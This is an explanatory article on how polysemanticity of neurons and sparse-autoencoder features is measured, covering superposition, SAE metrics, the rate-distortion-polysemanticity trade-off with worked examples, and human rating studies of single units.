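# Measuring how many concepts a neuron or sparse-autoencoder feature responds to

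## What a polysemanticity score measures

A polysemanticity score estimates how many unrelated concepts one unit inside a neural network responds to. A unit is called monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several. The scores come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers in this field want to explain a network part by part, so they need parts with short descriptions.

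A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it turns every token into a list of numbers called the activation vector. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation on that token. A neuron fires when its activation is clearly above zero.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 such neurons. One neuron fires on a mixture that no ordinary word covers: academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a page) and Korean text. The researchers then trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations of the 512 neurons in terms of 4,096 learned units, or dictionary features. One of these features fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the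 tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Even the neuron whose activity tracks this feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

The Arabic feature matches Arabic script imperfectly. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activate it are in Arabic script, compared with 98% of those that activate it above 5. It also fails to fire on some Arabic tokens, including the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the". Whether the feature counts as monosemantic depends on how a score treats the weak activations and the missed tokens, and scores differ on this.

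### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers have long known that one unit can respond to many things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces this observation to Hinton's connectionist work of 1981 and notes that neuroscientists call it mixed selectivity. People often confuse the observation with its leading explanation, which is newer.

That explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, and a network can use one to represent a concept instead of giving the concept its own neuron. A layer of 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents 5,000 concepts in that layer, some of their directions must overlap, so reading off one concept also picks up traces of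 others.

The overlap does little harm if concepts are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one number stores two concepts, adding 1 when the first is present and subtracting 1 when the second is present. A decoder that interprets positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second fails only when both are present and cancel. If each concept independently appears in 1% of inputs, this happens on average once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder recovers about 99% of each concept's variance. A purely linear decoder recovers half, however rare the concepts are. Training can produce such arrangements without their being designed in. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that neurons in small models shifted from monosemantic to polysemantic as the concepts in the data became rarer.

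If concepts outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to several concepts. But neurons can respond to several concepts even when concepts don't outnumber them. Shi and colleagues take two concepts stored on two neurons, one each, and rotate the pair of directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both concepts, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost, so the neurons are polysemantic without superposition.

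Training can also favour a polysemantic neuron because it gives a lower loss. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, which never occur together and each have a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. They had also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found neurons that mixed concepts.

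Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, which the existence of polysemantic neurons does not prove. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each concept to have its own. A polysemanticity score therefore describes a unit, meaning one chosen axis of the representation. Rotating the axes can change every score without changing the representation's geometry.

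### Sparse autoencoders and their three standard numbers

An SAE is an attempt to find better axes. It takes an activation vector $x$ and computes, for each of its $m$ dictionary features, an activation

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This is the encoder. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

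$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The encoder weights $w_i$ and the biases determine when a feature fires, and the decoder direction $d_i$ is what it writes when it does. Training adjusts all of them to minimise, on average over many inputs,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x).$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Designers would like to penalize the number of active features, but, as Barez and colleagues explain, that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. Designers penalize the sum of activations instead. Barez and colleagues also explain that designers usually fix the length of every $d_i$ at 1 because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its directions to match, which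 would leave just as many features active. A common variant, Top-K, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input.

Papers describe a trained SAE with three numbers. Width is the number of features in its dictionary; Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs from 512 to 131,072 features wide on the same 512 neurons. L0 is the average number of features active on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Explained variance is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

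$$1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

with $\bar{x}$ the average activation vector.

For example, a layer has two neurons, and its SAE has width three, decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and $b_d = 0$. Four inputs produce the activation vectors (4, 0), (0, 3), (3, 4) and (1, 1). Only feature 1 fires on (4, 0), at strength 4; only feature 2 fires on (0, 3), at strength 3; and only feature 3 fires on (3, 4), at strength 5. These three reconstructions are exact. Only feature 1 fires on (1, 1), at strength 1, and the reconstruction (1, 0) has a squared error of 1. Every input has one active feature, so L0 is 1. The four activation vectors have mean (2, 2), and their squared distances from it are 8, 5, 5 and 2, which sum to 20. The explained variance is therefore 1 − 1/20, or 95%.

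If feature 2 also fires at strength 1 on the vector (1, 1), the reconstruction becomes perfect. Explained variance rises to 100% and L0 to 1.25. The total training loss over the four inputs is 1 + 13λ for the sparser solution and 14λ for the denser one, so the sparser solution has the lower loss only if λ is above 1.

This arithmetic does not involve concepts. In the sparser solution, feature 1 fires on both (4, 0) and (1, 1), and whether that makes it polysemantic depends on what those two inputs are. The feature is monosemantic if both are Arabic text, but polysemantic if one is Arabic text and the other is a list of car prices. L0 and explained variance are the same in either case. This is why polysemanticity needs a separate score, and why there is theoretical work on whether limiting features to single concepts means giving up some sparsity or reconstruction accuracy.

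### Four questions about one unit

"Is this unit monosemantic?" runs together questions that can have different answers for the same unit.

One measure is precision, the share of inputs activating the unit that contain the concept. For the Arabic feature it is 81%, about 620 times the share of Arabic script in the data. Bricken and colleagues reasonably put most of their effort into measuring precision, because the typical polysemantic neuron has low precision. To get the figure, they wrote a formula that uses only the characters in a piece of text to estimate how likely it is to be in Arabic script. They concede that they picked features for which such a formula is easy to write. It would be harder to write one for text about fantasy games, another of their examples, because that text has no characteristic alphabet.

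Precision is also easy to overestimate when triggers are rare. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If someone describes it as the Socrates feature and checks that description on 100 random tokens, the sample will contain neither trigger about 99% of the time. The wrong description then passes because it correctly predicts that the feature won't fire on any of those tokens.

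Recall is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the unit fires. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe a dictionary feature that fires only on apostrophes but misses many of them, because other features cover those in "we'll" and "don't". With high precision and low recall, the feature is hardly polysemantic, but it would make a poor apostrophe detector. The Arabic feature similarly doesn't fire on "al-", where a different Arabic feature does. When a more specific feature takes over cases in this way, researchers call it feature absorption. High recall alone doesn't show that a unit is specific to a concept either, because a unit that fires on everything has perfect recall for every concept. Some measures combine precision and recall. Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74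 between the Arabic feature's activity and their formula over 40 million tokens, but that number alone doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses.

Both of these questions concern the encoder. Whether the decoder direction carries one concept is a separate question, and its answer can differ. Zhang and Wang found two features in one SAE, one that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the features fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). When the researchers added each direction to the model's activations at places where neither feature was active, both raised the model's score for the same next token on most of the 18 prompts. The features are separate and fairly clean in what triggers them but nearly duplicates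 in what they write, a pattern Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. A feature can also fire on one concept but write a blend of that concept and another that often occurs with it.

The remaining question is whether the unit has one effect on the model's output. Researchers test this by switching the unit off, running the rest of the model and seeing which predictions change. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and the main effect of removing Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe feature was to make the model less likely to predict "s" next. This evidence is valuable because the SAE is not trained on the model's output, so a match between what activates a feature and what the feature does is not an artefact of the training loss.

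Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and interventions on those activations change the behaviour associated with both. A neuron that fires on two concepts but influences the output for only one would therefore fail a precision test without being polysemantic in their sense. More generally, Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is that information is present in the activations, and the highest is that an account of the feature predicts the network's behaviour under changes it was not fitted to. They caution that evidence for one level does not settle another. High precision is evidence for claims at the lower levels, but showing an effect on behaviour requires an intervention.

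### Choices behind every score

Even to measure a single property, such as precision, anyone building a score must first make some choices that the data cannot determine.

Polysemanticity scores require a set of concepts. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, even if it has no human name. In practice, nearly all scores use concepts that people, or language models trained on people's text, can put into words. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that if a concept is just a set of inputs, then the inputs that activate a unit are themselves a concept, and the unit is polysemantic only relative to the human vocabulary.

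In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, a search for features that stand for "begins with b" found units that also fire on getBean and listBox. A fairer description of such a unit would be roughly "has the letter near the start", a coherent pattern that was missing from the list of concepts, so the unit counts as impure when scored against "begins with b". Only 5% of the SAE-letter pairs examined yielded a unit that approximately matched its letter. A low score can therefore mean that the unit mixes concepts or that the scorer's list lacks the right one, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

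Published definitions of polysemanticity differ on whether the things a neuron responds to must be unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* requires them to be. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which applies the term to learned features as well as neurons, requires them to be semantically distinct, and the formal definition of Barez and colleagues likewise requires only two distinct concepts. A unit that fires on algebra and geometry is therefore polysemantic under the last two definitions but monosemantic under the first, because both topics belong to mathematics. The neuron that responds to a mixture of non-English languages is similarly hard to classify, because the mixture could be one concept, "not English", or a dozen.

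This is the problem of granularity, and it has a large effect on scores. Suppose a collection of text has 50 passages on algebra, 50 on geometry and 300 on other mathematics, and a unit fires on exactly the algebra and geometry passages. The unit has 50% precision and 100% recall for "algebra", but 100% precision and 25% recall for "mathematics". Zhang and Wang argue that one can check monosemanticity only against a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail, and they connect that level to the width of the dictionary. An SAE with fewer features than concepts must leave some concepts out or merge them, while one with more features than concepts must leave features idle or give several to one concept. Nobody knows the right number of features for a real language model. As width grows, broad features tend to give way to narrower ones (feature splitting), so comparing two dictionaries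 of different widths against one fixed list of concepts partly measures which dictionary is closer to the list's level of detail.

A polysemanticity score also depends on whether it counts weak activations. The Arabic feature has a precision of 81% when every activation is counted and 98% when only those above 5 are. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that their apostrophe feature fires more weakly on other punctuation. Bricken and colleagues defend the emphasis on strong activations by arguing that these change the output more. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic in their one-layer model, but they acknowledge relying on conjecture and heuristic argument for deeper models. Their defence is sensible, but a score based only on a unit's strongest examples will miss a second concept that activates the unit at half strength.

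Finally, a dictionary's score has to be computed from the scores of its features, usually as a plain average. This gives a feature that rarely matters the same weight as one that is active everywhere. Zhang and Wang measured how unequal features are using dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation on an input. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fire most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation.

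They then tested features from more than 600 SAEs. A language model read a written description of a feature and had to rank three passages by how strongly they activate it, a task on which guessing succeeds one time in six. It got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap is small, about a third of the SAEs did not show it, and it was not statistically significant for two of the seven designs. It was widest for the BatchTopK design, at 5.9 percentage points. A gap that size is enough to change the order of two SAEs with similar averages, and in such a case a plain average overstates the scores of the features that carry most of the activation.

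## Why reconstruction, sparsity and single-concept features compete in theory

An SAE's training loss does not measure how many concepts each feature responds to. Theoretical work since 2022 gives reasons to expect that the solution with the lowest loss will not always give each feature one concept. This work first addressed the networks that researchers study with SAEs, and then the SAEs themselves.

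### How a network shares its dimensions

The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* had to compress a list of concept strengths into a narrower layer and then restore the list. For a purely linear network, the loss is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 ,$$

where $W_i$ is the direction that the network gives concept $i$ and $I_i$ is the importance of getting that concept right. The first term falls as the network represents more concepts. The second is interference between overlapping directions, and in a linear network it always makes extra concepts a bad bargain. Applying a ReLU to the output changes this: when only one concept is present, interference that pushes an absent concept below zero now costs nothing. With five concepts and two dimensions, a network gave the two most important concepts a dimension each if concepts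 were common. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, the network fitted in four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this into a budgeting problem. They define the capacity of a concept as the fraction of a dimension it receives:

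$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A concept at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, two concepts with opposite directions of equal length have ½ each, and an ignored concept has 0. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. The loss is lowest when a little more capacity would reduce it at the same rate, $\lambda$, for every concept that shares a dimension. The most important concepts have the maximum capacity of 1, and the least important have 0 because even a first small amount of capacity for them would reduce the loss at a rate below $\lambda$.

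In a model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, concepts share dimensions if their importance lies between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$, where $k$ is the kurtosis, a statistic that rises as concepts become rarer. At $k = 11$ the range is $\lambda/5$ to $\lambda$, and at $k = 3$ it vanishes, so no concepts share. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved upper and lower bounds on the loss of such networks. The bounds are tight when concepts are very rare, and they corroborate some of the 2022 findings.

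One of those findings is that if two concepts $a$ and $b$ tend to occur together and the network has room for only one direction, it represents their combination, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and discards the difference. An SAE with too few features may similarly combine two such concepts into one feature.

### A measure of polysemanticity for known concepts

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) treats an SAE as a compression scheme. The rate $R$ is L0, and the distortion $D$ is the average squared error of the reconstruction. Information theorists have studied the trade-off between rate and distortion since Shannon, and the paper adds polysemanticity as a third quantity.

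To define it exactly, they assume that the true concept directions $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are known and that each activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. For a dictionary of $m$ features with directions $d_i$,

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big).$$

If two concepts point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), a feature along (1, 0) has cosines of 1 and 0 with them and contributes 1 − 1 = 0. A feature that mixes the two equally has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, which squares to 0.5, so it contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A dictionary with one feature of each kind has $P = (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25$. An equal mix of three concepts would contribute two thirds, while a mix of two concepts in the ratio 3 to 1 contributes only 0.1.

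$P$ measures only mixing, so a dictionary in which every feature points at the same concept scores a perfect 0, as Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge. So does a dictionary whose features point in the right directions but often fail to fire. $P$ is also more lenient when concepts overlap. An equal mix of two concepts contributes 0.5 if their directions are orthogonal, but only 0.4 if their directions have a cosine of 0.2. These limits are acceptable for a theory of mixing, and $P$ avoids the problem of choosing a list of concepts because the set-up supplies one.

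### Why the best rate cannot improve under a tighter limit

The central object of the theory is the rate-distortion-polysemanticity function,

$$R^{*}(D_0, P_0) = \inf\{R(\theta) : D(\theta)\le D_0,\; P(\theta)\le P_0\},$$

the lowest rate that any SAE $\theta$ in a given class can achieve while keeping distortion within $D_0$ and polysemanticity within $P_0$. If the limit $P_0$ tightens, this lowest rate can rise or stay the same, but it cannot fall. Every SAE that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one, so tightening only removes candidates. The cheapest flat with a balcony can't be cheaper than the cheapest flat. The same argument applies to the lowest distortion achievable at a given rate.

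This proof needs no assumptions about the data or the SAE, but it establishes very little. It uses nothing about polysemanticity, so it would work equally well if $P$ were any other number attached to an SAE. It allows the price of purity to be zero, and Mencattini and colleagues agree that for some data it is. It also concerns only the best SAE under each set of limits, so it doesn't rank two particular SAEs. This matters because Mencattini and colleagues later use it to test practical scores.

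To put a size on the price, they add assumptions. Concept directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the SAE has no biases, and each feature writes an all-or-nothing sum of concepts: a concept is either fully in the sum or absent from it. Consider a monosemantic SAE of this kind whose features never fire falsely or duplicate one another. Each concept present in an input is either written by a feature, which adds 1 to the rate, or missed, which adds 1 to the squared error. Averaging over inputs gives

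$$R + D = \text{expected number of active concepts}.$$

For a monosemantic SAE, therefore, any reduction in rate raises distortion by the same amount, so the sum of the two stays constant. The SAE can only choose which concepts to leave out, so its possible positions form a discrete set and the curve of best rate against distortion is a staircase. A polysemantic SAE can achieve a lower sum by representing two concepts with one active feature.

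### Three concepts and two features

The smallest interesting case in the paper has three concepts $i$, $j$ and $k$, and an SAE with two features, which can both be active at once ($K = 2$). Let $i$ be thunder, $j$ lightning and $k$ chess. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that thunder and lightning are present and chess is not, and similarly for the other combinations.

One option is to have separate features for lightning and chess and to ignore thunder. The other is to keep the chess feature and replace the lightning feature with a joint one, which fires only when thunder and lightning are both present and then writes both. Mencattini and colleagues show that the joint feature gives the lower error exactly when

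$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}.$$

Suppose the left side is 0.20 + 0.03 and the right side is 0.05 + 0.02. The table gives plausible values for the remaining events, chosen so that thunder is the rarest concept and so the best one for a monosemantic SAE to leave out.

| Concepts present | Probability | Error, separate features | Error, joint feature | Active, separate | Active, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
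| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thunder | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lightning | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thunder, lightning | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thunder, chess | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lightning, chess | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 0.03 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **0.28** | **0.12** | **0.61** | **0.54** |

The two options differ in only four rows. The joint feature removes one unit of error whenever thunder and lightning occur together, which has a total probability of 0.23, and adds one whenever lightning occurs without thunder, which has a total probability of 0.07. Its average error is therefore lower by 0.16. It also lowers the rate from 0.61 to 0.54, so it is better on both of the numbers that researchers usually report. It is worse only on $P$, which rises from 0 to 0.25.

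The sum rule shows how much higher the rate must be to get the same accuracy from pure features. The expected number of active concepts is 0.28 + 0.30 + 0.31 = 0.89, which equals the rate plus distortion of the separate features (0.61 + 0.28). For the joint version, rate plus distortion is only 0.66. A monosemantic SAE would need a rate of at least 0.77 to reduce its error to 0.12, however many features it had. Mencattini and colleagues call this extra rate the rate tax. With only two features, no monosemantic SAE can reach that error.

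Feature hedging means merging concepts to compensate for a shortage of features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) identified it in *Feature Hedging* and traced it to the reconstruction loss. In the three-concept case, hedging is the best available solution, so better training would make the SAE more likely to find it. Mencattini and colleagues show that a form of feature splitting can be the best solution for the same reason. The SAE then has no feature for chess, one for thunder with lightning and another for lightning alone. This is better than the separate features only if $p_{ij} > p_k + p_{ik} + p_{jk}$. The left side is 0.20 and the right side is 0.28, so splitting is worse here.

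### Co-occurrence or correlation?

Chanin and colleagues attribute hedging to correlation between concepts, but Mencattini and colleagues disagree. Correlation compares how often two concepts occur together with how often they would by chance. Mencattini and colleagues' inequality instead compares the probability of lightning with thunder to the probability of lightning without it. The inequality therefore favors the joint feature if thunder accompanies lightning more than half the time, whether or not the two are correlated.

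Two examples show where this makes a difference. Suppose first that all three concepts occur independently, each in 60% of inputs. Their correlation is zero, but the joint feature has the lower error, 0.48 against 0.60 for the separate features. Now suppose that lightning and chess occur independently, each in 10% of inputs, and that thunder occurs in 4%, always with lightning. The correlation between thunder and lightning is about 0.61, but the separate features have the lower error, 0.04 against 0.06, because most lightning occurs without thunder.

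But the first case depends on concepts being very common. If thunder occurs in fewer than half of all inputs, it can accompany lightning more than half the time only if the two are positively correlated. Concepts in language models are usually far rarer, so the inequality implies that this kind of hedging requires positive correlation, but correlation alone is not enough.

Both cases also depend on the simplifying assumptions, such as all-or-nothing mixing. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) instead allow a feature to mix two concepts in any proportion. They prove that, for an SAE with two features, no biases and only one feature active at a time, the lowest error always involves some mixing if the two concepts ever occur together.

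The reason is visible in the geometry. Suppose the first feature points at concept 1 and tilts by an angle $\theta$ towards concept 2, and both concepts have strength 1. On inputs with concept 1 alone, the tilt adds an error of $\sin^2\theta$, which for small angles is about $\theta^2$. On inputs with both concepts, the error falls from 1 to $1-\sin 2\theta$, a saving of about $2\theta$. A small enough tilt always saves more than it costs. The best angle satisfies

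$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2P_{12}}{P_1},$$

where $P_{12}$ is the probability of both concepts and $P_1$ that of concept 1 alone. If concept 1 occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with concept 2 in 10%, the best tilt is about 17 degrees and the feature contributes 0.08 to $P$. With the two percentages swapped, the tilt is about 40 degrees and the contribution is 0.42. So the threshold of one half disappears, and in its place the degree of mixing rises smoothly with co-occurrence. This supports the claim that co-occurrence alone can cause mixing, but it removes the cases where strong correlation causes none.

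The assumption of zero biases matters more, and it causes a problem even in the three-concept example. Without a bias, an encoder's response to thunder and lightning together is the sum of its responses to each, so it can't fire on the pair without also firing on at least one of them alone. A bias of −1 fixes this, because an encoder that responds with 1 to each concept then outputs 1 for the pair and 0 for either alone. But if the encoder may have a bias, the decoder should be allowed one too, as in ordinary SAEs, and this changes the comparison.

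Because the decoder bias is part of every reconstruction, it can supply the average amount of a concept that has no feature. In the example with three independent concepts, the best decoder bias reduces the error of the separate features from 0.60 to 0.24. The joint feature, with its decoder refitted, improves only from 0.48 to 0.30, so the separate features now have the lower error and hedging no longer has an advantage. In the example in the table, where thunder and lightning are strongly correlated, the joint feature still has the lower error, 0.11 compared with 0.20.

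There is a general reason for this. Take a feature that fires at strength 1 exactly when concept 1 is present. The best reconstruction when it is off is the average of those inputs, which the bias supplies. The best reconstruction when it is on is the average of the other inputs, so the decoder direction has to supply the difference between the two averages. The amount of concept 2 in that direction is therefore

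$$P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1).$$

This is zero for independent concepts, positive for positively correlated ones and negative for negatively correlated ones. Without a bias, the second term disappears, leaving only co-occurrence.

Experiments with trained SAEs match the version that includes biases. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single feature on two concepts that occurred independently, in 25% and 20% of inputs. The feature represented only the first concept, and the decoder bias included the second at a strength of 0.2. When the second concept was more likely to occur with the first, the feature also represented some of the second, unless the sparsity penalty was high. The feature included a negative component of the second concept when that concept was less likely to occur with the first, and a higher penalty did not prevent this.

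Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern in SAEs that had enough features but too low an L0. They varied the correlation between one concept and four others from −0.5 to 0.5. The mixing followed the sign of the correlation, and there was none at zero correlation, even though the concepts still occurred together by chance. Mencattini and colleagues' conclusion holds for the model they analyse, but correlation looks like a better guide to mixing in SAEs as people train them.

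### Dropping the other assumptions

The conflict can arise even when concepts are not exactly orthogonal. Mencattini and colleagues trained Top-K SAEs on 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the directions have to overlap, and varied the strength of a penalty on polysemanticity. At a fixed limit on the rate, lower polysemanticity came with higher distortion, and at a fixed limit on distortion, it came with a higher rate. The exact arithmetic does not carry over to real activations, because the sum rule and the staircase depend on every concept having the same strength whenever it appears. If missing one concept adds nine units of error and missing another adds one, rate and distortion no longer trade off one for one.

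An SAE can mix concepts even when it has a feature for each one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with 50 features. With L0 set to 11, the SAE recovered every concept. With L0 set to 5, it mixed correlated concepts in all its features and had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE built from the true concept directions and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88, so choosing between the two by sparsity and reconstruction would mean rejecting the correct dictionary. With L0 set to 18, some features were also mixed, although many were still correct. In theory, loosening the limit on L0 cannot make the optimum worse, but training may not find the purest solution that the looser limit allows.

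When a dictionary is wider than the number of concepts, single-concept features no longer conflict with reconstruction, but they still conflict with sparsity. In the thunder example, three pure features reconstruct every input perfectly at a rate of 0.89. Seven features, one for each possible combination of concepts, do too, but at most one is active at a time, which lowers the rate to 0.60 and raises $P$ from 0 to 0.31. No real dictionary could hold every combination, since 20 concepts already have more than a million, but it can hold the common ones. Chanin and colleagues attribute feature absorption to the same pressure to use fewer active features. Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, whereas hedging gets worse as they get narrower, so changing the width tends to exchange one problem for the other.

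Hedging also appears in SAEs trained on a real language model, whose true concepts are unknown. Chanin and colleagues reasoned that if an existing feature contains part of a concept that has no feature of its own, it should lose that part once the concept gets its own feature. They took trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, added 64 new features and continued training. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions and with an SAE given the same extra training but no new features. This movement shrank as the SAEs got wider but was still present at 65,536 features, the largest width they tried. In a separate trial, they added a single feature, which fired on references to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets.

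All of these results assume that a concept is a direction. Zhang and colleagues instead define a concept as a set of inputs, and derive a limit that does not depend on sparsity or reconstruction. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so a single feature can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept's examples from all other inputs. No single feature can isolate a concept surrounded by others, however wide the autoencoder is, though several features can sometimes do so jointly if only the concept's examples activate all of them. If other inputs lie between the concept's own examples, as they would inside a ring, even a combination of jointly active features cannot isolate it.

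Mencattini and colleagues conclude from their theory that only different training data, not a better architecture or optimiser, can lower polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion. That follows only for an SAE that is already optimal, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that trained SAEs can fall short of this. They trained two SAEs of the same width on the same synthetic data, starting one at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2, and finished both at the correct L0 of 11. The first learned the true concepts, but the second still had many mixed features at the end.

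## Human judgement of single units

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a real language model, so researchers have often shown people what activates a unit and tested whether they can make sense of it. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defends this approach on the grounds that many everyday categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions, so there may be no formal test of whether a unit matches one. Researchers can still measure how well people predict what the unit responds to.

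### Rating a unit on a rubric

Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 features and neurons from their one-layer model, working blind. Jermyn first interpreted each unit from the text that activates it and the next tokens it promotes. The rubric then gave up to 14 points: 3 for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it and 3 for how specific it was. A unit that lost marks on promoted tokens could regain one point if the misfits had clearly weaker effects.

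The choice of examples mattered as much as the rubric. The researchers divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them so that weak activations counted too. Jermyn scored 412 intervals. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature interval scored 12. The researchers considered any score above 8 quite interpretable. The interpretations fit stronger intervals better than weaker ones.

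One rater's habits are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 0 to 12. But the total reflects more than polysemanticity. A unit that fires on only one concept and promotes unrelated tokens can still score 11. A unit that responds to a single broad concept, such as "not English", loses points for specificity.

### Choosing between two images

Vision researchers had already tested human judgement of single units using a task with a right answer. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activate a unit of an image classifier, next to images that activate it least. Participants then chose which of two new images also activates the unit strongly. Ten people averaged 92% correct when the reference images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images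 optimised to activate the unit, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants.

These figures come from the easiest version of the task, because the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 units in nine models. People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the reference images were photographs. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme new images, taken from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance.

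People can also choose correctly without understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reran the task on two of the same models but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, above the 50% expected from guessing. Participants could still see the images that activate the unit least, and could rule out a new image that resembled them. If those images all showed corn, for example, participants could guess that a new picture of corn was the wrong answer without knowing what the unit responds to.

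In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline from its score and conclude that the order reverses, with a gain of 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32. But as a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, the gains are 58% and 57%, which is a tie. The control experiment therefore weakens the case for the original ranking but doesn't establish the opposite one.

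Colin and colleagues then replaced the two-image choice with tasks that participants could not answer by elimination. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people on SAE features from six vision models. Some participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to fire, and others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On a scale where 50 is chance, median click scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, to 86 for a model trained on labelled images. Participants' descriptions also agreed least for DINOv2 features, yet their average confidence was highest for these features, at 3.68. This is a reason to doubt rubrics that award points for confidence.

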